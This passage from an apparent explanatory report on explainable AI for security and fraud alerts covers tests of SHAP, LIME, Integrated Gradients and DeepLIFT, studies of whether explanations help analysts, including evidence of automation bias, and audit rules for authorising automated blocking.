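Caraker and colleagues suggest using the average in that situation too, but this seems a mistake. A US lender must give the reasons it actually used, and an average over 25 models mostly describes models that were not used for the decision. The same applies to a blocked login. Grouping is better than averaging for explaining a single alert, though averaging suits general statements about which features matter. If the company gives the two logs one shared value, failed logins get 0.5 and the country gets 0.4 in both the original model and the twin.

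### Removing top-ranked features

If an attribution is faithful, replacing a highly ranked feature with its baseline value should change the score more than replacing a low-ranked one. The usual measure is the correlation between the attributions and the drops in score. For the login alert, it can distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one:

| Input set to 0 | Drop in score | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | SHAP for the twin |
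|---|---|---|---|---|
| First log (a) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unusual country (b) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second log (c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the drops | | 0.997 | 0.92 | −0.74 |

The last column shows the result if the company accidentally explained the wrong version of the model. The negative correlation makes the error obvious. But a small difference between two methods is not evidence that one is wrong. Integrated Gradients scores lower than SHAP even though both attributions are exact, because the test favors methods that measure something close to the effect of removing one feature at a time.

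When the correlation is near zero or negative, the company should first check that the test and the explanation used the same model version, output scale and baseline. If they did, showing analysts the rescored results is safer than showing them the attribution. The test itself can also cause a low correlation, because removing one of two linked features creates an impossible input.

Retraining the model without a feature avoids impossible inputs, but it tests whether other features can replace that feature rather than how much the original model relied on it. In Tolay's data, XGBoost's built-in importance measure, which is separate from SHAP, gave most of the weight to a feature called Number. When Tolay removed it and retrained the model, the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, fell only from 0.98560 to 0.98557. The other features evidently carried the same information. Similarly,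 a login model retrained without the first log could use the second and detect just as many attacks, even though the original model depended entirely on the first.

### Four methods on real network alerts

Kalakoti and colleagues ran several such tests on 2,000 alerts from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). Their neural network correctly classified about 99.6% of the alerts in a test set with roughly equal numbers of important and irrelevant alerts. They compared LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for an alert with its output for a reference input, then traces the difference back through the layers.

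| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with drops in score (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Largest change after a nudge (lower is better) | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Spread of credit over many features (lower is simpler) | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Overlap with the analysts' five features (higher is better) | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |

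Monotonicity measures how consistently features with larger attributions have larger effects on the score. DeepLIFT did best on every measure except simplicity, and Kalakoti and colleagues recommend it for this kind of model.

The faithfulness result is the most important, but it has limits. The correlation for Integrated Gradients averaged 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so it was probably negative for many alerts. This may be partly because the network is so confident. When a probability is almost exactly 1, removing a few features may hardly change it, which leaves little variation for any attribution to correlate with. Repeating the test on log-odds would show whether this matters.

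The nudge result is harder to interpret. The formula measures the absolute change in the attribution, so a method that produces small attributions gets a low figure. Part of LIME's high figure may also come from its random sampling rather than from the nudge.

The last row measures how well an explanation agrees with TalTech's analysts, who named five features that matter when they judge an alert. It does not measure faithfulness, because the network may have learned to use other features. If the network relied on a bad feature, a correct explanation would show this and score lower for disagreeing with the analysts. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the model as well as the explanation method.

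### Randomising the weights

A neural network's weights hold what it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change a faithful explanation. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared each new explanation with the original.

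Some methods for images produced explanations that did not depend on the network's weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. Such an explanation would outline the object in a picture even if the network had learned nothing, and that outline can make the explanation look convincing.

For tables of alerts, the company can compare the rank order of the features before and after randomizing the model, but it should also compare their attribution values. Shuffling the login model's coefficients could give 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.1a²b. The SHAP value then rises from 0.5 to 0.65 for a and falls from 0.4 to 0.25 for b, but the order stays the same. With so few features, an unchanged order can easily be a coincidence, so the company should repeat the test with several random models. It should be especially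 careful with Integrated Gradients, because a feature far from its baseline may rank high even in a random network.

Decision trees have no weights to randomise, so the company can use a second test from Adebayo and colleagues, which shuffles the "attack" and "legitimate" labels in the training data and retrains the model. If the explanations still look the same, they do not reflect what the model learned from the labels.

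Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images. A published result for photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on fraud alerts, and the company should run the test on its own model and data.

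None of the five tests guarantees an honest explanation, because people can deliberately build models that mislead explainers.

### Running time

Tolay also timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 traffic records, using an ordinary Windows computer:

| Detector | 5,000 records | Per alert | Per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 700.759 s | 140 ms | 38.9 hours |
| Single decision tree | 5.643 s | 1.1 ms | 18.8 minutes |
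| XGBoost | 1.471 s | 0.29 ms | 4.9 minutes |

The last column assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of events, and Tolay timed each batch of 5,000 only once. Still, the 476-fold difference between the random forest and XGBoost is too large to be chance. Part of the reason is that the forest's trees could be 20 levels deep and XGBoost's only 8, and TreeSHAP's computation grows with the square of the depth and with the number of leaves.

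The two detectors were about equally accurate, so choosing between them means trading speed against stability. The forest had the most stable explanations and the fewest false alarms, while XGBoost had the fastest explanations and the least stable top five features.

Explaining alerts one at a time takes longer per alert than explaining them in a large batch. A single XGBoost explanation took 3.3 ms, about 11 times the average in the large batch, while scoring the record took only 0.27 ms. A company that wants an explanation before an instant decision should plan for the single-alert time. KernelSHAP is much slower. Patel needed about 2.5 seconds per explanation for a model with 12 inputs, so explaining a million events would take about 29 days.

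The stability tests multiply this computing time, but a company only needs to run them on a sample. Even retraining is practical for models of this size. Tolay's XGBoost detector took 35 seconds to train, so training 25 versions would take about 15 minutes.

### Explaining only some events

Tolay tested whether a company could save time by choosing which events to explain. When half the records were attacks, explaining only those the detector marked as attacks saved about 51% of the work. However, this left every attack the detector missed unexplained. Explaining only uncertain cases, with an attack probability between 0.4 and 0.6, saved more than 99.5% of the work but covered almost none of the real attacks.

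Tolay's preferred rule is to explain every alert, plus any other event whose attack probability exceeds a very low threshold, such as 0.0065 for XGBoost. The threshold is set on past data so that the explained events include a chosen share of the attacks the model missed.

| Share of missed attacks explained | Work saved, half attacks | Work saved, original mix |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 28–32% | 3.3–3.7% |
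| About 95% | 15–23% | 1.7–2.6% |

The rule saves little work on the original mix because about 95% of those records are attacks, and it selects nearly all of them for explanation. On most company networks, most traffic is legitimate. Tolay's figures imply that, at the 95% target, the rule selects about 53% of legitimate traffic for explanation with XGBoost. On a network with hardly any attacks, it would therefore save a little under half of the work.

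Explaining only the alerts would save far more time there. The random forest raised false alarms on 0.23% of legitimate records, so a million legitimate events would produce about 2,300 alerts. Explaining those would take just over five minutes, compared with 39 hours for all the events.

The extra explanations under Tolay's rule also have no obvious reader. Most cover events that raised no alert, and computing an explanation does not reveal a missed attack. For most companies, it seems better to explain the alerts, store the inputs and model version for every other event, and explain a missed attack once someone discovers it.

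## Whether explanations help people judge alerts

An attribution can pass every test of stability and faithfulness without helping the analyst who reads it. The case for explaining alerts before acting on them depends on people recognising an error when they see a bad reason, and only experiments with people can test whether they do. The fairest experiments compare people who see only an alert's score with people who also see an explanation, because the score is useful on its own.

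### Students judging alerts with SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants, nearly all of them students. In the first, 102 undergraduates decided whether a model had correctly marked each of ten people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence score. Each case appeared twice, first without SHAP values and then with them.

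Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small study can miss a real difference, so Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. They ruled out a change of more than five percentage points in either direction. Participants always saw the SHAP values on their second look, so any benefit from thinking twice would have made SHAP seem more helpful. But some participants may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

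The second experiment avoided that problem by showing everything at once. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions about pupils' mathematics results from 13 facts about each pupil. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but this result is much weaker evidence because the data were compatible with both a large benefit and a large harm.

Seeing SHAP values changed what participants considered but did not make them noticeably more accurate. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw that absences had a large SHAP value. In written reflections on the first experiment, participants said they trusted the model's score less when SHAP showed an odd reason for it, which is how supporters of explanation hope people will behave.

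Students guessing incomes don't represent fraud investigators well, and an explanation can do little to simplify a case with only five facts. Professionals with complicated cases might benefit more from explanations.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge alerts, working with three professional analysts who review payments for a large online retailer. They reported that explanations significantly improved the analysts' accuracy. Three years later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues found no benefit when they repeated the study with the same analysts and retailer but new payments and a more realistic design. They reported this result in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

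| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Payments in each condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |

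The revenue measure reflects the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. Declining a legitimate $100 payment costs the retailer about $80, with $50 lost because half of these customers give up on the purchase and $30 lost in future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs about $300, including lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues express the total loss as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

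| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% | 49% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% | 49% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 82% | 38% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter, an older method for trees | 10.0% | 66 s | 81% | 41% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83% | 39% |
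| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% | 39% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% | 30% |

The score alone made the analysts 28 seconds faster. Adding TreeSHAP explanations made them 16 seconds slower than with the score alone and did not significantly change losses, accuracy or escalations. Explanations that used random features, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address, did about as well as the real ones.

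The analysts still felt more confident with real explanations. The share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than ten percentage points higher than with the score alone, while the placebo explanations produced no such rise. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a nonsensical one, but this did not improve their decisions.

The fall in fraud caught, from 49% to about 39%, was not statistically significant, as each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation, so part of the delay may come from its novelty.

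The change in fraud rate helps show why a realistic design matters. An analyst who approves every payment stops no fraud, but is 85% accurate when 15% of payments are fraudulent, which is better than any row in the table. The same analyst would be only 50% accurate in a test with 50% fraud, so accuracy in such a test is a poor guide to performance at work. However, the new measure can't fully explain the different conclusion, because explanations did not improve accuracy in the second study either. The fraud rate, the option to escalate and the number of payments all changed at once, so it is unclear which mattered most.

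An explanation can also look useful because a study didn't test the prediction alone. In a 2018 study by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists used recorded data from operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation than without either. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that none of them saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction may account for the whole improvement.

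### Eight versions of SHAP

The largest of these experiments on SHAP tested whether a different kind of SHAP value would help more. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets: card payments, two sets of loan data, incomes and the health of pregnant women. Participants saw the case's data and the model's score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The screen looked the same for all eight versions of SHAP, and participants did not know which one they were seeing.

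For each case, participants decided whether it was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 4.5, or being right 82% of the time. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means a worse result.

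| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in its range, with equal probability | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from past cases, drawn separately for each feature (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
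| Values that would change the model's output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores (filtered) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

Accuracy and confidence are relative to seeing no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. Four of the estimated odds ratios are above 1 and four are below, which does not suggest a benefit common to all the versions. A benefit from one particular version is harder to rule out. For the joint-marginal version, the standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.7, so someone who was right 75% of the time without an explanation could be right 71% to 84% of the time with one.

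The pattern is clearer for confidence, where all eight estimates are above 1. The largest is 1.58, for the conditional version. With an effect of that size, if people were strongly confident in half of their decisions without the explanation, they would be strongly confident in about 61% with it. The counterfactual and average versions had nearly as large an effect.

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest and the all-zero baseline most confusing. If they called the average explanation clear 75% of the time, these ratios would mean about 82% for the joint-marginal version and 63% for the all-zero baseline. They also found the filtered version confusing. A company that uses it to explain why it blocked one login but allowed others should check that its analysts understand the comparison.

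Standard measures of quality did not predict these reactions. Explanations that used the all-zero baseline did best on a feature-removal test of faithfulness, but people found them the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence. Faithfulness is still worth testing, because a clear explanation of something the model did not do is worse than a confusing one, but good results on these measures can't replace a test with people.

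Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a serious risk of automation bias. Their data give some reason for concern. Participants were wrong more often when the model's score was further from the truth, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Each step up on the study's scale of model error multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19 and the odds of higher confidence by 0.80. Some of those cases may have been hard for anyone, though. It would be more direct evidence of automation bias if explanations made people follow wrong scores more often, but the published analysis does not make that comparison.

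### What security analysts want from an explanation

Security teams have their own habits and tools, so results from fraud detection may not apply to them. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks. They showed each person an alert from a conventional detection rule and a similar alert from a neural network. The neural network's alert came in three forms: without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. The explanations listed the three most important features.

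Some participants valued the new information. One thought SHAP and LIME would speed up the work by pointing to features "I never would have thought of checking". But as a group, participants saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert and thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. Many wanted to know more about the model as a whole, such as its past performance. They also wanted context that attributions don't contain, including which machines the alert concerned and how earlier alerts of the same type had turned out.

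Eriksson and Grov's interviews collected opinions about a few example alerts and did not measure whether anyone judged alerts better with explanations. A feature that an analyst would never have checked may be a real clue or a quirk of the training data, and you can't tell which from an interview.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, studied explanations that analysts wrote themselves. Twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own network and justify each verdict. They used their normal tools and saw no AI explanations. They got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%), but gave a correct reason for only 22 of them.

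The gap between judging alerts correctly and explaining them was widest for a group of alerts that developers' ordinary work had set off. Eleven analysts correctly called the group a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Participants often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's database of machines. More experienced or more confident participants did not reliably give better explanations.

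If skilled people are usually right without being able to give the reason, it seems inconsistent to reject an accurate model because its verdicts also come without reasons. On the other hand, a correct verdict with no reason is hard for a colleague to check, and Moosmann et al. conclude that analysts need tools to help them understand and express why a verdict is right.

An attribution may not be the right tool for judging alerts. All twelve analysts recognised one set of alerts as a false alarm, and eight explained it correctly, because the database identified the machine responsible as the company's own vulnerability scanner. An attribution would probably have pointed to the large number of connections, which an attacker's scan would also produce.

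### Comparing styles of explanation

If attributions are a poor fit, another style of explanation may work better. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

| Style | Accuracy | Average time | Mental workload (0–100) |
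|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display, such as a probability bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Hybrid: a confidence bar, with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Explanations of what would have changed the recommendation led to significantly better accuracy than either a confidence display or written reasons alone, but they also took the most time and effort. Rescoring an alert with different inputs may also help, since it produces the same kind of information. Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

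The experiment didn't test alerts without explanations, so even the best style may be no better than the alert alone. It was also small, with 96 judgements per style. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting design advice as preliminary. The study also reports higher scores on a trust questionnaire as better "trust calibration". Calibrated trust means trusting the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, which a general trust score can't measure.

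### When the advice is wrong

Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent measured what people do when the advice in front of them is wrong. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, gives a verdict and writes a short justification. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, assigned 167 professional security analysts at random to three groups, each of which judged queues of 25 emails:

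- The control group had 52 people, who saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI.
- The blind group had 59 people, who saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but did not know that an agent had arranged them.
- The aware group had 56 people, who saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts, its justifications and a note on how often it is right.

Comparing the blind and aware groups separates the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts and justifications. On the original mix of emails, about 12% of which were malicious, Bono calculates that the agent helped analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The order accounts for 83% of that gain, and the verdicts and justifications for 17%. The calculation assumes that analysts review only the emails the agent marked as malicious, so most of the gain comes from skipping harmless emails.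 With a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times, but the split is the same.

The trial had no group that saw verdicts without justifications, so the 17% doesn't measure what explanations add. The verdict alone could account for all of it. The justification was also in a separate file that participants didn't have to open.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing some of its verdicts and writing a plausible justification for each new verdict. Each queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless.

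| Email | Agent's verdict | Correct in aware group | Correct in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

The last row is strong evidence of automation bias. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, the share of people who missed the attack rose from 17% to 46%. Many of them evidently looked no further because the agent gave a reassuring verdict with a plausible reason.

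Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, because the difference in the third row is small and not statistically significant. They also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group did. However, each participant judged only one harmless email with a wrong verdict, so the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points. The aware and control groups being compared also saw the emails in different orders, which may explain part of any difference in the table.

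Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but reports the unfavourable result clearly. Bono argues that the result supports the product's normal practice of closing emails without human review when the agent classifies them as harmless, because people mostly agree with the agent. That conclusion seems too strong, because people in the aware group still caught more than half of the attacks that the agent missed.

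Other research on automation bias is inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI for analysis and decisions. In some, people followed wrong recommendations, while in others there was little or no such effect, even when the AI played a similar role. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the inconsistency to vague descriptions of tasks and too little testing with the intended users. They also note that overloaded users may either accept whatever the AI recommends or ignore it altogether. An organisation therefore can't assume that its analysts will behave like those in a published study.

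### Faster reviews at JD.com

Field tests avoid artificial tasks, but they often measure what is easy to record. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer whose risk analysts investigate suspicious orders, such as bulk purchases that may be for resale. The company randomly sent 80% of live cases to a new system, in which a language model judges the case and writes out its reasoning. The other 20% went to the old system, which filled in a template with the features that had most influenced its models.

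Average review time fell from 15.24 minutes with the old system to 3.13 minutes with the new one. The slowest 5% of cases took more than 8.5 minutes, compared with more than 45 minutes before. Experts accepted 82% of the system's conclusions, up from 31%.

This is a large practical gain, and it suggests that written reasoning suits investigators better than a list of important features. But the company replaced the judging system and the explanations at the same time, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

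Lu and colleagues did not report how often the analysts' final decisions were right, so their results on speed and acceptance do not show whether the analysts judged alerts more accurately. In a separate test on 1,000 cases with known answers, the old system wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases as malicious, while the better version of the new one wrongly flagged 10%. The new system caught slightly more of the malicious cases, 84% compared with 82%. Experts in the field test therefore accepted far more conclusions from the new system, although it was, on balance, about as accurate as the old one and raised more false alarms. They may have accepted more because the reasoning let them confirm good conclusions quickly, or because the fluent text led them to check less. Giving the experts some cases in which the system's conclusion was wrong would have shown which explanation was correct.

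### When checking is cheap

People have a reason to follow advice without checking it when checking takes longer than it seems to be worth. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking quick, and otherwise just gives people more to read. After so many disappointing results, this may be the best argument for explanations, because it can be used to predict when they should work.

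It also fits several of the findings. The vulnerability scanner was easy to recognise because a single database look-up confirmed what it was. An attribution rarely makes checking that quick, because the analyst still has to find out who was trying to log in. That could be why TreeSHAP slowed down the fraud analysts without making them more accurate.

People might catch real mistakes more often than Microsoft's trial suggests. Bono made sure that the false justifications in the trial did not obviously conflict with the emails, so participants could detect the error only by examining the email itself. Real mistakes may be easier to spot, for example if the agent describes a link that isn't there.

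By this argument, a more useful explanation for the login alert would be, "Eleven failed logins from Portugal since 09:14. The user's calendar shows a trip to Lisbon this week." An analyst can confirm both statements in seconds, and the second adds evidence that the model lacked. An attribution can help the writer choose what to include in such a note.

### Testing explanations on your own alerts

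Since results vary so much between tasks and teams, a company that wants to rely on explanations should test them with its own analysts. The experiments above suggest a design:

1. Collect past alerts with known outcomes, old enough that nobody remembers them. Include false alerts, and also some attacks that the model scored too low, because wrong reassurance did the most harm in Microsoft's trial.
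2. Prepare at least three versions of each case: the event data alone, the data with the score, and the data with the score and the explanation. A fourth version, with an explanation taken from a different alert, shows whether any plausible text would have the same effect.
3. Decide at random which version each analyst sees, and mix the versions throughout the test so that practice does not favour one of them. No analyst should see the same case twice.
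4. Let analysts use their normal tools and all their normal options, including escalation.
5. Record the verdict, the time taken and the analyst's confidence for each case, before revealing the outcome.
6. Decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the cost of the explanations, and how large a decline would rule them out.

The company should report accuracy separately for real and false alerts, because a single figure can hide automation bias. Suppose that analysts judge 50 real and 50 false alerts in each version, with these invented results:

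| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts confirmed | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alerts dismissed | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct overall | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong verdicts given with strong confidence | 6 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The explanation didn't change overall accuracy in the test, but it made analysts more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right, and more confident when they were wrong. At work, where perhaps only 9% of alerts are real, the same behaviour would reduce accuracy from about 62% to 54%. The company can add extra real alerts to the test so that there are enough of them, as long as it then recalculates the results for the actual mix of alerts and the actual cost of each mistake.

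Small tests can detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at the usual significance level, a company needs about 350 verdicts per version. Six analysts who each judge 60 cases per version would give enough. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% requires nearly 1,500 verdicts per version. These figures assume that verdicts are independent, so the company will need somewhat more if each analyst gives many of them. To measure the effect on false alerts alone, it needs that many verdicts on false alerts.

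A team too small for this can combine results over several months. The longer period also shows whether the effect lasts, since analysts may read explanations carefully in the first week and ignore them by the tenth.

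## Deciding when a model may act without review

Neither the login model nor SHAP can distinguish an employee on holiday from an intruder abroad. Before a company lets the model block logins without review, it needs to know what share of blocked logins come from employees, and explaining each block more carefully won't provide that figure. Automatic blocking may be acceptable if one blocked login in a hundred is an employee's, but probably isn't if fifty are.

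Authorisation is the decision to let a model take a given kind of action without prior human review. It depends on the error rate of a class of actions, such as one-hour blocks on logins that score 0.8 or more, whereas an attribution describes a single score. The company measures the error rate by auditing a random sample of the blocks, which means investigating each one until it knows who was logging in.

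### How many audits are enough

Suppose the company will authorise automatic blocking if at most 1% of blocks are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, n random audits would find no error with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the company audits 299 random blocks and all of them turn out to be right, it can be 95% confident that at most 1% of blocks are wrong. In general, the number of audits without error is

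n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error limit and δ is the accepted chance of passing a system that breaks the limit. At 95% confidence, a limit of 5% needs 59 clean audits and a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995.

The company can also allow one error if it does 473 audits, or two if it does 628. It has to choose the number of audits beforehand, because carrying on to 473 after finding an error in the first 299 makes a bad system more likely to pass.

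Even a good model can easily fail this test. If 0.5% of its blocks are wrong, which is half the limit, a sample of 299 has only a 22% chance of containing no wrong blocks. A limit of 1% is also hard to meet when attacks are rare. To meet it, the detector in the base-rate example could wrongly block only about one in a million legitimate logins. With its precision of 9%, it would probably fail at the first audit.

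The figure of 299 rests on four assumptions:

- The company chooses the audited blocks at random. Complaints and cases that looked odd to an analyst are not a random sample.
- Each audit establishes the truth. Where it can't, the safe course is to count the unresolved block as an error.
- The company tests once. If it draws a new sample every month until one is clean, a model with 1% wrong blocks has a 46% chance of passing within a year.
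- Future blocks resemble the audited ones.

The last assumption fails when there is drift, a change in the events or in how well the model judges them. Suppose a software update makes thousands of phones retry old passwords. The share of wrong blocks could jump from 0.5% to 5% overnight, and last quarter's 299 clean audits would not show it. Late labels (confirmed outcomes that arrive long after the event) then delay the discovery. An employee abroad may not report a wrong block for two weeks, so if the company counts every block as right until someone complains, the newest blocks always look the most accurate.

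### Why past data cannot guarantee today's error rate

Collecting more audits does not remove this problem. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Jie Deng proves this by imagining two worlds in which the organisation has seen the same scores, audits and outcomes. The model's current actions whose outcomes are still unknown all turn out to be right in one world and all wrong in the other. Any rule based on the evidence so far leads to the same decision in both worlds. So no such rule can automate anything and also guarantee that the current error rate is below a limit, unless something restricts how the error rate can change.

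The proof is simple, and similar reasoning applies to any prediction from past data. It is useful in practice because it shows that the audits leave out an assumption about how quickly the share of wrong actions can rise. Monitoring the scores for drift doesn't supply that assumption, because the scores can stay the same while that share rises.

### Deng's procedure

Deng's procedure, published in August 2026, makes the organisation write this assumption down as a number. The bank first fixes its scoring model, up to 40 candidate thresholds for approving payments and up to 40 for blocking them. It sets an error limit for each action, which is the share of fraud it will accept among approved payments and the share of legitimate payments it will accept among blocked ones. It also sets an allowance for change, which is the most it thinks the error rate could rise per day. The bank then repeats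 seven steps in every period:

1. Select payments for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. Use only the audits whose outcomes have arrived.
3. For each candidate threshold, take the audits from a time window chosen in advance. Count the audits and errors, and work out the average age of the evidence.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate, then add the daily allowance multiplied by the average age. Authorise the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
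5. Use the highest authorised threshold for approvals and the lowest for blocks. If an action has no authorised threshold, turn it off.
6. If the two score bands overlap, keep automatic approval and turn off automatic blocking.
7. Send every other payment to a reviewer, and count the audits of automated payments as part of the reviewers' workload.

On one day in a dataset of online payments, the system had 6,643 audits to support approving payments that scored 0.0373 or less. The audits were 15 days old on average and had found 85 errors. With an allowance of zero, the upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Reviewers handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approvals, so they still saw 24% of the payments. Of the approved payments, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent.

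The bound in step 4 is stricter than the one behind the 299 example because each extra threshold or period is another chance to pass by luck. With 40 thresholds for each action, a 1% limit and no allowance for change, Deng's formula requires 784 clean audits for the first period and 1,461 for the thirtieth.

The allowance for change can matter even more. Suppose the login model blocks 20 logins a day, outcomes arrive three days later, and the company assumes the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day. If it audits two blocks a day, it needs 150 days to collect 300 audits. If those audits find no errors, the upper bound is 0.99%. But the evidence is 77.5 days old on average, which adds 0.78 points and puts the total well above the 1% limit. No other window works at this audit rate, because a shorter one has too few audits and a longer one relies on older evidence. With seven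 audits a day, a 90-day window gives 630 audits, a bound of 0.47% and an allowance of 0.48 points, for a total just under the limit. The company would then be investigating about a third of its blocks, but the audits would not slow the response to an attack because they take place after the model has acted.

### Automation rates and review workloads

Deng tested the procedure on three sets of past transactions, with simulated audits and outcomes that arrived three periods late. These are the results with no allowance for change:

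| Data | Limit on fraud among approvals | Decided automatically | Reviewed by a person | Actual fraud among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.4% |
| Card payments (ULB) | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.01% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.9% |

The two middle columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automatic decisions. Nearly all of the automatic decisions are approvals. Only the Bitcoin data produced enough evidence for automatic blocking, even though the limit on wrong blocks was a generous 5%. This part of the result is less encouraging for a company that wants to act against suspicious events.

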